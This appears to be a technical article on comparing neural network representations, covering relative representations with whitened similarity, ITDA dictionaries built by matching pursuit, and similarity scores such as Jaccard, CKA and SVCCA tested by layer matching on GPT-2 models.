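Euclidean distance is unaffected by a shift of the mean but changes with scale, so Hüttebräucker and colleagues divide each distance by the average length of the anchors. Distances also keep information about an activation's length, so the original activation can be recovered exactly if there are more anchors than coordinates. *From Bricks to Bridges* (2023) combines the lists from cosine, Euclidean distance and two other distances, which avoids having to choose one.

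A simple remedy for uneven spread is to subtract the mean, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation and then take the cosine. García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Representations*, prove that shifting the activations, reordering their coordinates or rescaling each coordinate separately does not change the resulting list of similarities. They also report better stitching on a multilingual text task. However, a general rotation now changes the list.

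They consider this loss small because, in high dimensions, reordering a random vector's coordinates can closely approximate any given rotation of it. I find this argument weak for comparing networks. As they acknowledge, the right reordering differs from vector to vector, but a comparison would need the same reordering for the activation and all its anchors. Their method is better suited to neurons inside an MLP, where common activation functions allow reordering and rescaling, than to the residual stream, where separate training runs can differ by a rotation.

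### The whitened inner product

Whitening is a change of coordinates after which the activations have mean zero and spread equally in all directions. Svendsen and colleagues whiten both the activation and the anchor, then take their dot product. With μ for the mean activation and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction, the similarity is

s(x, a) = (x − μ) Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)ᵀ.

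Unlike cosine, this formula does not divide by the two lengths, so it keeps information about length.

No invertible affine map changes its value. Suppose a second network turns every activation x of the first into xM + c, where M is an invertible matrix. The mean becomes μM + c, so the difference x − μ becomes (x − μ)M. The covariance matrix becomes MᵀΣM. Substituting these into the formula gives

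(x − μ) M (MᵀΣM)⁻¹ Mᵀ (a − μ)ᵀ = (x − μ) M M⁻¹ Σ⁻¹ (Mᵀ)⁻¹ Mᵀ (a − μ)ᵀ = (x − μ) Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)ᵀ.

If the mean is zero and the variances are 100 and 1, the similarity between the stretched vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) is 10 × 10 / 100 − 1 × 1 / 1 = 0. It was also 0 before the stretching, when both variances were 1.

| Similarity function | Rotation | Same factor for all coordinates | Shift of the mean | Separate factor for each coordinate | Any invertible linear map |
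|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | unchanged | changes | changes | changes | changes |
| Euclidean distance | unchanged | changes | unchanged | changes | changes |
| Cosine | unchanged | unchanged | changes | changes | changes |
| Cosine after standardising each coordinate | changes | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| Whitened inner product, exact form | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

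The entries for the first three functions come from the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, except those in the column on separate factors, which a calculation like the one above confirms.

The objection Kornblith and colleagues raised against scores that ignore every invertible linear map also applies to the last row of the table. If we estimate the covariance from no more inputs than the network has coordinates, and the inputs' activations are linearly independent, whitening places them all at equal distances from one another, so every pair of different inputs has similarity −1 in every network. (Σ has no ordinary inverse in this case, so we use the pseudo-inverse.) The covariance estimate therefore needs many more inputs than coordinates. Even then, whitening gives directions that hold mostly noise the same weight as the directions in which activations vary most.

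Svendsen and colleagues stabilise the estimate by shrinkage. They replace Σ with

Σ_λ = (1 − λ)Σ + λ(tr Σ / d)I + εI,

where tr Σ / d is the average variance per coordinate. They set λ to 0.15 and ε to a tiny constant. This mixes the measured covariance with one that is equal in all directions, so that directions with very little variance count for less.

Shrinkage can have a large effect on the invariance when activations are very anisotropic, although they say it can break it only slightly. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, shrinkage changes the variances to about 92.6 and 8.4, and the similarity of the stretched vectors becomes 0.96 instead of 0. Rotations and shifts still have no effect, and uniform rescaling has almost none.

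### Testing learned anchors with whitening

Svendsen and colleagues used zero-shot stitching to compare learned anchors and whitening with random anchors and cosine similarity. They learned P without the network that supplied the test features, but computed that network's mean and covariance from its own activations.

The image test used CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes and four pretrained networks: RexNet and three versions of the ViT transformer. The text test classified Amazon reviews in five languages as positive or negative, with a separate BERT model for each language. Both tests used 300 anchors and six random seeds. The table gives F1 scores for selected pairs, and PARAM Multi is the learned version. The last column gives the scores of an ordinary classifier trained and tested on the raw activations of the network that supplies the features.

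| Features from | Classifier trained on | Random anchors, cosine | Learned anchors, whitening | Features' own coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RexNet | ViT-S | 56.7 | 78.6 | 81.6 |
| ViT-S | RexNet | 71.1 | 88.1 | 90.3 |
| ViT-B | RexNet | 77.7 | 91.6 | 93.2 |
| French BERT | English BERT | 68.6 | 92.0 | 93.8 |
| Chinese BERT | English BERT | 81.2 | 86.9 | 88.4 |

In each of these pairs, the new method scores within about three points of what the features' own coordinates score. Most of the improvement does not depend on the alignment penalty, since PARAM Single scores 76.9 on the first pair. PARAM Single too needs inputs that all the networks have processed.

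The first row also casts doubt on the earlier results for RexNet. Moschella and colleagues report a similar score, 59.8, for the same two networks with the roles reversed, where the classifier is trained on RexNet and applied to ViT-S features. Their other RexNet results show the same reversal, so one of the two papers has probably swapped its labels. Svendsen and colleagues' labels are more plausible, because when stitching works well the score should rise with the quality of the network supplying the features, as it does in their table.

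The largest differences came from language models. The researchers ran GPT-2, GPT-2 medium, TinyLlama and Gemma 3 1B, whose activations have between 768 and 2,048 coordinates, on 3,300 English sentences generated from templates. They recorded each sentence's activation at its last token. For every ordered pair of models, they then checked whether a test sentence's list in the first model was closer to the same sentence's list in the second model than to any other sentence's list there.

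The closest list belonged to the right sentence in 0.3 to 9.9% of cases with random anchors and cosine similarity, and in 82 to 96% with learned anchors and whitening. With learned anchors and whitening, the right sentence was also among the five closest at least 97% of the time.

From Gemma to GPT-2 medium, the baseline found the right sentence 0.33% of the time and had it among the five closest 1.67% of the time, with no variation between seeds. These figures equal 1/300 and 5/300, which we would see if there were 300 test sentences (the paper does not state the number) and every query returned the same five. A large shared mean could cause that by making all the lists nearly identical.

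The baseline follows Moschella and colleagues in not subtracting the mean. Svendsen and colleagues did not test cosine on centred activations, so we don't know how much of the gap would remain after this simple correction. Their results show that uncentred cosine with random anchors can fail badly on language models, but they are weaker evidence that language models need the full whitening.

### Why whitening alone can make things worse

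Svendsen and colleagues separated the effects of the two changes by testing all four combinations of random or learned anchors with cosine or whitening, at several anchor counts. Learned anchors with whitening always gave the best accuracy. With cosine, learned anchors did about as well as random ones. Whitening with random anchors ranked matching inputs higher than cosine did, but often gave lower classification accuracy.

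They tentatively attribute this to some random anchors lying near the origin and producing small, noisy entries. That seems unlikely in networks with hundreds of coordinates. Before shrinkage, the average squared length of a whitened activation equals the number of coordinates, so a typical random anchor in a 768-coordinate network has a length of about 28. The learned anchors are the ones near the origin, because the length penalty pushes their lengths towards 1. Noise in single inputs could also be the cause, because whitening amplifies it in low-variance directions and learned anchors average some of it out. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

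Whitening is not a safe replacement for cosine in an existing set-up with random anchors. Centring the activations and keeping cosine is a smaller change, and it removes the distortion that is easiest to detect.

### Limits of the new method

PARAM needs thousands of inputs that correspond across networks. These are easy to get for two image networks, which can process the same photographs, but harder for models of different languages. PARAM also forms its anchors by mixing activations, so the anchors have to lie among those activations, and a narrow set of inputs limits what they can describe.

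The covariance estimate is least reliable in the language-model test, where the reported gains are largest. That test had only 3,300 sentences for up to 2,048 coordinates, so its results probably depend on the shrinkage setting. The sentences also came from templates, so the test does not show whether anchors learned on them would work on ordinary prose.

The proof covers only affine differences between networks of the same width, and Svendsen and colleagues say that stitching may fail when networks differ in strongly nonlinear ways. If one network gives two kinds of input the same activation and another gives them different activations, no choice of anchors or similarity function can make their lists agree.

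## Building a dictionary by greedy selection with matching pursuit

A sparse code describes an activation using only the few stored activations that rebuild it best, rather than comparing it with every anchor as a relative representation does. Leask and colleagues' method, ITDA, searches for these few with matching pursuit, an algorithm that Mallat and Zhang published in 1993. ITDA also uses matching pursuit to decide which activations to store.

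The dictionary for one layer of Llama 3.1 70B, a large open language model, has 17,939 atoms, and each activation can use up to 40 of them. There are about 10¹²² ways to choose 40 atoms, too many to try them all. Matching pursuit is a greedy algorithm that picks one atom at a time and never removes one it has picked.

### Matching pursuit step by step

Let x be the activation and d₁, …, d_n the atoms. Each atom is scaled to length 1. The residual r is the part of x that the code doesn't yet reconstruct. At the start, every coefficient is 0, so r equals x.

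1. Compute the inner product r · d_j for every atom.
2. Pick the atom d_k whose inner product is largest in absolute value, and call that inner product c.
3. Add c to the atom's coefficient, and subtract c d_k from the residual. (The vector c d_k is the projection of the residual onto the atom.)
4. Repeat until L0 steps are done, where L0 is the limit on the number of atoms.

The algorithm may pick the same atom twice, so a code has at most L0 atoms and sometimes fewer.

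Take a dictionary of three atoms, A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and D = (0, 1), and the activation (0.6, 0.8). (The letter C is for an activation that comes up later.)

| Step | Inner products with A, B, D | Atom picked | Coefficient | Residual | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.96, 0.8 | B | 0.96 | (−0.168, 0.224) | 0.078 |
| 2 | −0.168, 0, 0.224 | D | 0.224 | (−0.168, 0) | 0.028 |
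| 3 | −0.168, −0.134, 0 | A | −0.168 | (0, 0) | 0 |

With L0 = 2, matching pursuit gives a code of 0.96 for B and 0.224 for D. A better two-atom code is 0.6 for A and 0.8 for D, which reconstructs the activation exactly. Matching pursuit misses this code because it has to start with the best single atom, which is B.

The atoms need to have length 1. Suppose the only atom is (2, 0) and the residual is (1, 0). The inner product is 2, so the algorithm subtracts (4, 0) and leaves (−3, 0), raising the squared error from 1 to 9.

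### Why the error never grows

Write r′ for the residual after a step, so that r′ = r − c d with c = r · d. Since d · d = 1,

r′ · d = r · d − c (d · d) = c − c = 0.

The new residual is therefore orthogonal to the atom just used. The old residual is the sum of two perpendicular parts, r′ and c d, so by Pythagoras

‖r‖² = ‖r′‖² + c².

Each step lowers the squared error by c², so picking the atom with the largest |c| gives the largest drop possible in one step. In the example, the first step lowers the error from 1 to 1 − 0.96² = 0.078, and the second lowers it by another 0.224² = 0.050. A step leaves the error unchanged only if the residual is orthogonal to every atom, in which case no combination of atoms can reduce it further.

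*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) builds matching pursuit into a sparse autoencoder. It lists both properties and also states that, if the steps continue indefinitely, the residual converges to the part of the input orthogonal to the atoms' span. This holds when the algorithm picks the atom whose inner product has the largest absolute value, as ITDA does. The algorithm printed in the paper picks the largest signed inner product instead, and it can get stuck. At step 3 of the example, the inner products are −0.168, −0.134 and 0, so it would pick D with a coefficient of 0 at every further step, and the error would stay at 0.028.

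Picking by absolute value allows negative coefficients, which are harder to interpret. In the Llama dictionary, Leask and colleagues found that large negative coefficients made up less than 0.001% of the total.

A simpler method would take the L0 atoms with the largest inner products all at once. That works badly when atoms are similar, as stored activations often are. Suppose the dictionary also held (0.82, 0.572), a near-copy of B. Its inner product with the activation is 0.95, the second largest, so the simpler method would pick both B and the near-copy. Matching pursuit subtracts B's contribution first, which reduces the near-copy's inner product to about −0.01. Costa and colleagues point out that choosing all the atoms in one step is guaranteed to work only if no two atoms are very similar.

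### Orthogonal matching pursuit and gradient pursuit

The residual is orthogonal to the most recently selected atom but not always to earlier ones. After step 2 of the example, the residual's inner product with B is −0.134, so 0.96 is no longer the best coefficient for B.

Orthogonal matching pursuit, also from 1993, corrects this. It picks atoms by the same rule, but after each pick it recomputes the coefficients of all the atoms chosen so far by least squares. The residual is then orthogonal to all of them, so the algorithm never has to pick an atom twice. In the example, it also picks B and then D, but with coefficients of 0.75 and 0.35, which rebuild (0.6, 0.8) exactly. Plain matching pursuit leaves an error of 0.028. Recomputing the coefficients requires solving a small system of equations at every step.

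Gradient pursuit is a compromise that needs less computation than a full least-squares fit. After each pick, it moves the coefficients of all the chosen atoms once, in the direction that lowers the error fastest and by the distance that lowers it most. One move usually doesn't reach the least-squares solution. The basic version gives the same code as plain matching pursuit for two atoms, because the residual is orthogonal to the first atom and only the second coefficient moves, but the two methods can differ from the third atom on.

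All three methods solve a new problem for every activation, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns an encoder that produces the code in one pass. For the Llama dictionary, whose atoms have 8,192 coordinates, computing every inner product takes about 147 million multiplications. An encoder of the same size uses about that many in total, but a straightforward matching pursuit repeats them at each of its 40 steps. Storing the inner products between atoms can reduce this computation.

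### How ITDA chooses its atoms

So far the dictionary has been given. ITDA builds it by going through a set of inputs and keeping the activations that the dictionary can't yet rebuild:

1. Start with a few initial atoms.
2. For each new activation x, find a sparse code with at most L0 atoms and compute the reconstruction x̂.
3. Compute the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².
4. If the error exceeds a threshold τ, add x to the dictionary, labelled with its prompt and token position.
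5. Remove duplicate atoms and scale every atom to length 1.

Leask and colleagues call the error in step 3 a mean squared error, but their formula sums the squares without dividing by the number of coordinates. For GPT-2 small, the sum is 768 times the mean, so anyone reusing a threshold needs to know which of the two it applies to.

Matching pursuit doesn't use the labels, which are for interpreting the codes and comparing networks. ITDA's selection rule is deterministic and depends on the network's own activations, so the chosen labels carry information about the network. Random selection would make the comparison useless, because the overlap in labels would be small if each network had its own sample and complete if they shared one, regardless of how similar the networks were.

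The dictionary in the earlier example came from four activations, processed in alphabetical order with L0 = 1 and a threshold of 0.25. The first activation became the dictionary's first entry.

| Activation | Best atom so far | Inner product | Squared error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | none | | | start the dictionary |
| B = (0.8, 0.6) | A | 0.8 | 0.36 | add |
| C = (0.96, 0.28) | A | 0.96 | 0.078 | skip |
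| D = (0, 1) | B | 0.6 | 0.64 | add |

The result is {A, B, D}. Because all four activations have length 1 and each code uses only one atom, each error is 1 minus the squared cosine with the best atom. A threshold of 0.25 therefore means adding an activation if it is more than 30 degrees from the line through each stored atom. An activation pointing exactly opposite to a stored atom has zero error, because the coefficient can be negative.

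The rule still limits how similar atoms can be when L0 is larger. Matching pursuit's error never increases as it uses more atoms, so if the error for an activation of length 1 exceeds τ after several atoms, it also exceeded τ after the first. The absolute cosine between that activation and every stored atom must therefore be below √(1 − τ), which is 0.87 for τ = 0.25.

### Which pursuit ITDA uses

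Published descriptions of ITDA differ on which pursuit algorithm it uses. The main text of the ITDA paper describes plain matching pursuit, and its appendix gives that algorithm in full, but the pseudocode for training calls orthogonal matching pursuit. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko et al., 2025), which applies ITDA to an image generator, describes ITDA as using gradient pursuit.

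With L0 = 1, the three methods give identical codes, so they all produce the result in the example above. With L0 = 2 and the same threshold, the outcomes for A, B and C don't change, but the outcome for D depends on the method. Plain matching pursuit rebuilds D from B with coefficient 0.6 and then A with coefficient −0.48, which leaves an error of 0.41, so it adds D to the dictionary. Gradient pursuit does the same. Orthogonal matching pursuit rebuilds D exactly, as 1.67 times B minus 1.33 times A, so it doesn't add D.

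The choice of pursuit algorithm can change which labels enter the dictionary, so two networks should be compared only if the same algorithm built both dictionaries. Leask and colleagues have released their code, and anyone comparing new dictionaries with theirs should check which solver it calls.

The solver may matter less than the atoms for recovering the features a network uses. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Replacing the trained encoder with a solver that worked on each activation separately did not close the gap to the true features, because the learned atoms pointed in the wrong directions. The same solver recovered the features almost perfectly when it used the true atoms.

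### Choosing L0 and the threshold

A larger L0 usually gives smaller errors, so fewer activations pass the threshold and the dictionary stays smaller. If L0 is too large, the dictionary can stop growing, as it did after two atoms in the example with L0 = 2, because A and B span the plane. With no limit on the number of atoms it could use, orthogonal matching pursuit would exactly reconstruct anything in the span of the stored atoms, so each new atom would have to be linearly independent of the earlier ones. A dictionary for GPT-2 small could then never have more than 768 atoms. (Choosing a few data points whose span comes close to all the rest is a known problem called column subset selection.) Limiting the number of atoms per reconstruction allows the dictionary to hold more atoms than the activations have coordinates.

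A large L0 also makes the codes harder to interpret. Leask and colleagues used 40 atoms to decompose the Llama activation for the word "information" in a patent about a camera system. The atom with the largest coefficient, 4.2, comes from a text on electronic imaging. An atom from a sentence about gathering information on labour pains has a coefficient of 2.0, and one from a report on dental implants has a coefficient of 0.8. The first two are clearly related to the input by topic or wording. The dental atom is harder to explain and may only reduce the residual left by the other atoms.

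The list for this word shows only 23 atoms, although the limit was 40, and the smallest listed coefficient is 0.64. The list omits all coefficients below 0.0001, including negative ones, so most of the missing atoms probably have negative coefficients, though repeated picks could account for some. Adding up the listed atoms would not give the reconstruction.

The threshold controls the size of the dictionary indirectly. In a sparse autoencoder, the researcher chooses the number of learned directions and finds out how large the error is, whereas in ITDA the researcher chooses the acceptable error and finds out how many atoms it takes. With the four activations and L0 = 1, the threshold has this effect:

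| Threshold | Dictionary |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | {A, B, C, D} |
| 0.25 | {A, B, D} |
| 0.5 | {A, D} |

A squared error is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the activations. An error of 0.25 is a quarter of the squared length of an activation of length 1, but for an activation of length 100 it means a nearly perfect reconstruction. Shabalin and colleagues use the fraction of variance unexplained, which divides the error by the error from always guessing the mean activation. A value of 1 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean, and their values typically lie between 0.1 and 0.5. They found a suitable threshold by trying a range of values.

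The threshold is applied only when an activation arrives, so it doesn't guarantee that the finished dictionary reconstructs every activation that well unless L0 = 1. In that case, adding atoms never makes the best match worse. With a larger L0, a new atom can make an old reconstruction worse. For example, the atoms (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) reconstruct the activation (1, 1, 0) exactly with L0 = 2. If we add the atom (0.6, 0.6, 0.529), matching pursuit picks it first, because its inner product with the activation is 1.2, compared with 1 for each of the others. After the second pick, the squared error is 0.48, or 0.44 with orthogonal matching pursuit.

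### Initial atoms, batches and cropping

Leask and colleagues start the dictionary with the most frequent activations, although their pseudocode also allows a random sample. If a language model computes each activation from only the current token and the text before it, an activation repeats exactly only when all of that text repeats. The most frequent activations therefore probably come from the first token or two of many prompts. How often prompts open with a given word doesn't depend on the network, so two networks that process the same prompts would start from the same labels. With a random start, they would share labels only if both used the same sample.

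Batches save time, but they weaken the selection. Within a batch, the method compares all the activations with the dictionary as it was before the batch. Suppose the dictionary holds only A, and B arrives in the same batch as (0.6, 0.8). With L0 = 1, their errors against A are 0.36 and 0.64, so both go in. Had they arrived one at a time, the dictionary would already have held B, and (0.6, 0.8) would have had an error of only 0.078. Leask and colleagues filter out repeated activations afterwards, but these two have a cosine of 0.96, so a filter that removes only near-identical vectors would keep both. (Read literally, their pseudocode updates the dictionary after every activation, which would avoid the problem. Their text describes the batched version.)

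The Llama dictionary shows signs of such crowding. Five of the atoms in the code for "information" seem to come from one patent about a conductive part in an insulator, and they are numbered between 7,864 and 7,930. If atoms are numbered in the order they were added, a single passage may have supplied dozens in a row, even though the method kept only about 1.8% of the million activations it processed. Batching would explain such a run if all the tokens of a prompt arrive together, but so would a passage unlike anything before it.

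Cropping reduces the dictionary to a fixed size. Leask and colleagues crop their dictionaries to match the size of the sparse autoencoders they compare them with. After cropping, the threshold no longer limits the reconstruction error. If we crop {A, B, D} to its first two atoms with L0 = 1, the error for D goes back to 0.64, above the threshold of 0.25. Raising the threshold until the dictionary has the right size would avoid this, but it takes several runs.

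Shabalin and colleagues tried three changes to the algorithm: adding only the k activations that were rebuilt worst at each step early in training, storing the residual instead of the activation, and pruning the finished dictionary with k-means clustering. None clearly improved the balance between size and accuracy. Storing residuals would also spoil comparisons between networks. A residual depends on which atoms the dictionary held at the time, so two residuals with the same label could be left over from activations that were rebuilt in different ways.

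### Selecting atoms and learning them

Most older dictionary methods learn their atoms. Costa and colleagues describe the usual procedure as alternating between two steps, finding sparse codes with the dictionary fixed and then adjusting the dictionary to suit the codes. K-SVD, a classic method from 2006, works this way. ITDA keeps the first step but replaces the second with a choice of whether to store an activation. Adjusting the atoms would lower the error, but an adjusted atom would no longer be the activation for any input, so it would lose its label.

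Farthest-point sampling, described earlier, is closer to ITDA because it also adds the input that the stored ones represent worst. But it searches all the remaining inputs before each addition and stops at a chosen number of anchors. ITDA processes each activation once, in the order it arrives. This makes it practical for a million activations, but the resulting dictionary depends on that order.

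### Why rotating a network leaves the labels unchanged

Matching pursuit can run without ever using the coordinates of an activation. It needs the inner products between the activation and the atoms, those between the atoms themselves, and the squared length of the activation. Start with p_j = x · d_j for every atom and e = x · x. At each step, pick the atom k with the largest |p_k|, set c = p_k, and update

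p_j ← p_j − c (d_k · d_j) for every j, and e ← e − c².

The first line follows from taking the inner product of the new residual, r − c d_k, with d_j. The second is the Pythagorean result from above, so e is always the squared error.

In the example, the starting values of p for A, B and D are 0.6, 0.96 and 0.8. Because the activation has length 1, these values are also its relative representation with the three atoms as anchors. After matching pursuit picks B, the value for A becomes 0.6 − 0.96 × 0.8 = −0.168 and the value for D becomes 0.8 − 0.96 × 0.6 = 0.224, as in the table.

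Suppose a second network turns every activation x of the first into xQ, with QQᵀ = I. As shown earlier for anchors, all lengths and inner products are then the same in both networks. Both dictionaries start with the same labels. If their labels still match when the next input arrives, the pursuit picks the same atoms with the same coefficients and ends with the same error in both networks. The input is therefore added to both dictionaries or to neither, so their labels still match afterward. Scaling atoms to length 1 and removing duplicates don't affect the argument, because they too depend only on lengths and inner products. By induction, the two finished dictionaries have the same labels.

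The proof also covers orthogonal matching pursuit and gradient pursuit, since both compute their coefficients from the same inner products. As with the cosines to anchors, the second network can be wider than the first. The two runs must use the same inputs, order, batches and settings, and break ties between atoms in the same way.

Other differences between networks can change the labels. A shift of the mean alters the inner products, and doubling every activation multiplies the squared errors by four, so the threshold would have to change too. Even if two networks differ almost exactly by a rotation, an input near the threshold can get different labels. If its error is 0.249 in one network and 0.251 in the other, it is stored only in the second, and later activations in the two networks are rebuilt from different dictionaries.

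## Computing a similarity score and testing it on language models

Relative representations and sparse codes describe one activation at a time, but researchers often want a single number for how similar two layers are. For ITDA dictionaries, Leask and colleagues use the overlap between the two sets of labels. They mainly tested whether this score could pair each layer of GPT-2 with the same layer of a separately trained copy. The score matched or beat the four others they tried.

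### Four scores on the same activations

Suppose two networks process the same four inputs. The first network's activations are the ones from the dictionary example above.

| Input | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.96, 0.28) |
| C | (0.96, 0.28) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| D | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The Jaccard similarity of two dictionaries is the number of labels they share divided by the number of distinct labels in the two together:

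J(D₁, D₂) = |D₁ ∩ D₂| / |D₁ ∪ D₂|.

With one atom per code and a threshold of 0.25, the first network's dictionary has the labels {A, B, D}. In the second network, ITDA can rebuild B from A with a squared error of 0.08, so it skips B. It adds C (error 0.64) and D (error 0.36), which gives {A, C, D}. The dictionaries share two of four distinct labels, so their Jaccard similarity J is 0.5. Each dictionary shares a larger fraction of its own labels with the other, two-thirds. For two dictionaries of equal size, this fraction is 2J / (1 + J).

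For relative representations, a natural score is the average cosine between an input's list in one network and its list in the other. With A and D as anchors, B's lists in the two networks are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.96, 0.28), whose cosine is 0.94. The cosine for C is 0.80, so the average is 0.87. As in the word-vector experiment, the average can be high even when some inputs are matched wrongly. B's list in the first network is closer to C's list in the second, with a cosine of 0.96, than to B's own list there.

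Linear CKA, short for centred kernel alignment, uses the whole activation matrices X and Y. After subtracting the mean from every column, we compute

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Kornblith and colleagues derive the formula from the tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which hold the dot products between every two inputs. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up the results gives exactly ‖YᵀX‖². Linear CKA is therefore the cosine between the two tables, with each table read as one long list. In the example, ‖YᵀX‖² is 0.913 and the two norms are 1.158 and 1.224, so the score is 0.64.

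SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) takes four steps:

1. Subtract the mean from every column of both matrices.
2. Find each network's principal components, the directions in which its activations spread most, and keep enough of them to explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 99%.
3. Find the pair of directions, one in each network's retained components, along which the inputs' positions correlate most strongly. Find the next such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continue until the smaller network has no directions left.
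4. Average the correlations.

In the example, both components of both networks survive a 99% cut-off. The correlations are 1 and 0.53, and their average is 0.77.

The first correlation is perfect because there are so few inputs. After centring, each coordinate is a list of four numbers that add up to zero. Such lists form a three-dimensional space, and a network's two coordinates span a plane in it. Two planes through the origin of this space always share a line, so any two networks of this width would get a first correlation of 1. SVCCA therefore needs many more inputs than retained components, for the same reason that whitening needs many more inputs than coordinates.

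The same pair of networks thus scores 0.50, 0.87, 0.64 or 0.77, depending on the method. We can compare values of one score across pairs of layers, but a CKA of 0.64 doesn't indicate less similarity than an average cosine of 0.87.

### What each score ignores

| Score | Changes to a network that leave it the same | Information it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity of labels | Rotation, reflection | The atoms' vectors, and near misses between labels |
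| Average cosine of relative representations | Rotation, reflection, rescaling | The length of each activation, and directions that no anchor covers |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling, shift of the mean | Almost everything in low-variance directions |
| SVCCA | All of those, and any invertible linear map that keeps the retained subspace | How much each retained direction varies, and every dropped component |

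The Jaccard score counts only exact label matches, so it treats near misses as mismatches. If one network's dictionary contains the word "imaging" from a patent and the other's contains the next word, these don't count as a match, even if the two activations are nearly parallel in both networks. The first row omits uniform rescaling because the error threshold would have to change with it.

Linear CKA and SVCCA differ mainly in how they weight directions. Let uᵢ hold the inputs' positions along the first network's i-th principal component, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be proportional to the variance along it. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for the second network. Then

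CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² √Σⱼ μⱼ²).

Plain CCA, which SVCCA applies to the components it retains, does not weight components by variance. Its mean squared correlation is Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² divided by the number of components in the narrower network. If one component has 100 times the variance of another in both networks, agreement on the first counts 10,000 times as much as agreement on the second in CKA, while the two count equally in CCA.

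The weighting makes linear CKA stable but also insensitive. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) deleted principal components from a layer's activations, starting with the smallest, and compared the result with the original. The CKA distance stayed below the study's baseline until almost all the components were gone.

Other papers use the name Jaccard for different quantities, so their scores can't be used to judge the Jaccard similarity of two ITDA dictionaries. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) uses it for the overlap between an input's nearest neighbours in two networks, like the neighbourhood score in the word-vector experiment. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) uses it for the overlap between the tokens that activate one SAE feature and the tokens that activate another.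 It matched each of 12,288 features in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, to the most similar feature in Pythia, and the scores of these matches ranged from 0.234 to 0.411. The paper also notes that nobody has established what scores to expect in such a comparison.

### The layer-matching test

A similarity score needs a test with a known right answer. Kornblith and colleagues proposed one in 2019 as a sanity check. They trained ten copies of a network from different random starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they found the layer of another copy with the highest similarity score, and counted the match as correct if both layers were at the same depth. Accuracy is the share of correct matches over all layers and pairs of copies.

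Suppose two copies of a three-layer network have these scores:

| | Second copy, layer 1 | Second copy, layer 2 | Second copy, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copy, layer 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| First copy, layer 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| First copy, layer 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Along the rows, layers 1 and 3 of the first copy score highest with their counterparts in the second, but layer 2 scores highest with layer 3, so the accuracy is 2/3. Down the columns, all three layers of the second copy score highest with their counterparts, so the accuracy is 1. Each pair of copies counts in both directions, and averaging the two gives an accuracy of 5/6 for this pair.

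The original results depend heavily on the kind of network and on where in a layer the researchers read the activations. The table gives percentage accuracies for small convolutional networks trained on photographs and for the encoders of transformers trained to translate English into German. Each encoder had 12 sublayers, alternating between attention and MLP. "Before" means just before the attention or MLP step, and "after" means after its output joins the residual stream.

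| Score | Convolutional | Transformer, before | Transformer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 83.7 | 36.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 86.9 | 84.7 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 95.6 | 73.6 |
| CKA with a distance-based kernel | 99.1 | 96.5 | 98.1 |

The linear regression score is the share of one layer's variance explained by the best linear map from the other layer. The last row replaces the dot product between two inputs with exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between their activations and σ is 0.4 times the median distance. This version gives more weight to inputs whose activations are close together.

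On convolutional networks, linear CKA was almost perfect, while SVCCA did little better than the roughly 11% expected from guessing. These results are usually cited as evidence that CKA is better. But in the residual stream of the transformers, linear CKA did worse than both SVCCA and plain CCA. Choosing the kernel well made a difference of more than 20 percentage points.

Later studies broadly confirm that linear CKA can match layers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that it matched layers very well between separately trained networks, while distances based on Procrustes alignment and on a weighted form of CCA did worse. All the methods, including linear CKA, did poorly on vision transformers.

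In the same study, stitching with an adapter trained to minimise the combined network's task loss failed more seriously, often not even identifying a layer as more similar to itself than to other layers in the same network. Rebuilding an ITDA dictionary with the same inputs, order and settings gives the same labels and a Jaccard similarity of 1, so ITDA can't fail in this way under those conditions.

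### ITDA on ten GPT-2 models

Leask and colleagues ran the layer-matching test on five GPT-2 small models and five GPT-2 medium models, each trained from different random starting weights. They built a dictionary for the residual stream after each layer and compared labels. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and GPT-2 medium has 24, so random guessing would give accuracies of about 0.08 and 0.04.

| Score | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
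|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| SVCCA | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Linear CKA | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Relative representations | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| ITDA, Jaccard similarity | 0.88 | 0.89 |

ITDA and relative representations, which both describe activations relative to stored ones, did much better than CKA and SVCCA. ITDA was the only method whose accuracy didn't fall on the larger model, where each layer has twice as many candidates. Its lead over relative representations is less certain. Five models give 20 ordered pairs, so the accuracy on GPT-2 small is based on 240 matches, and the difference of 0.01 is two or three matches. On GPT-2 medium, the difference of 0.11 is about 53 matches out of 480.

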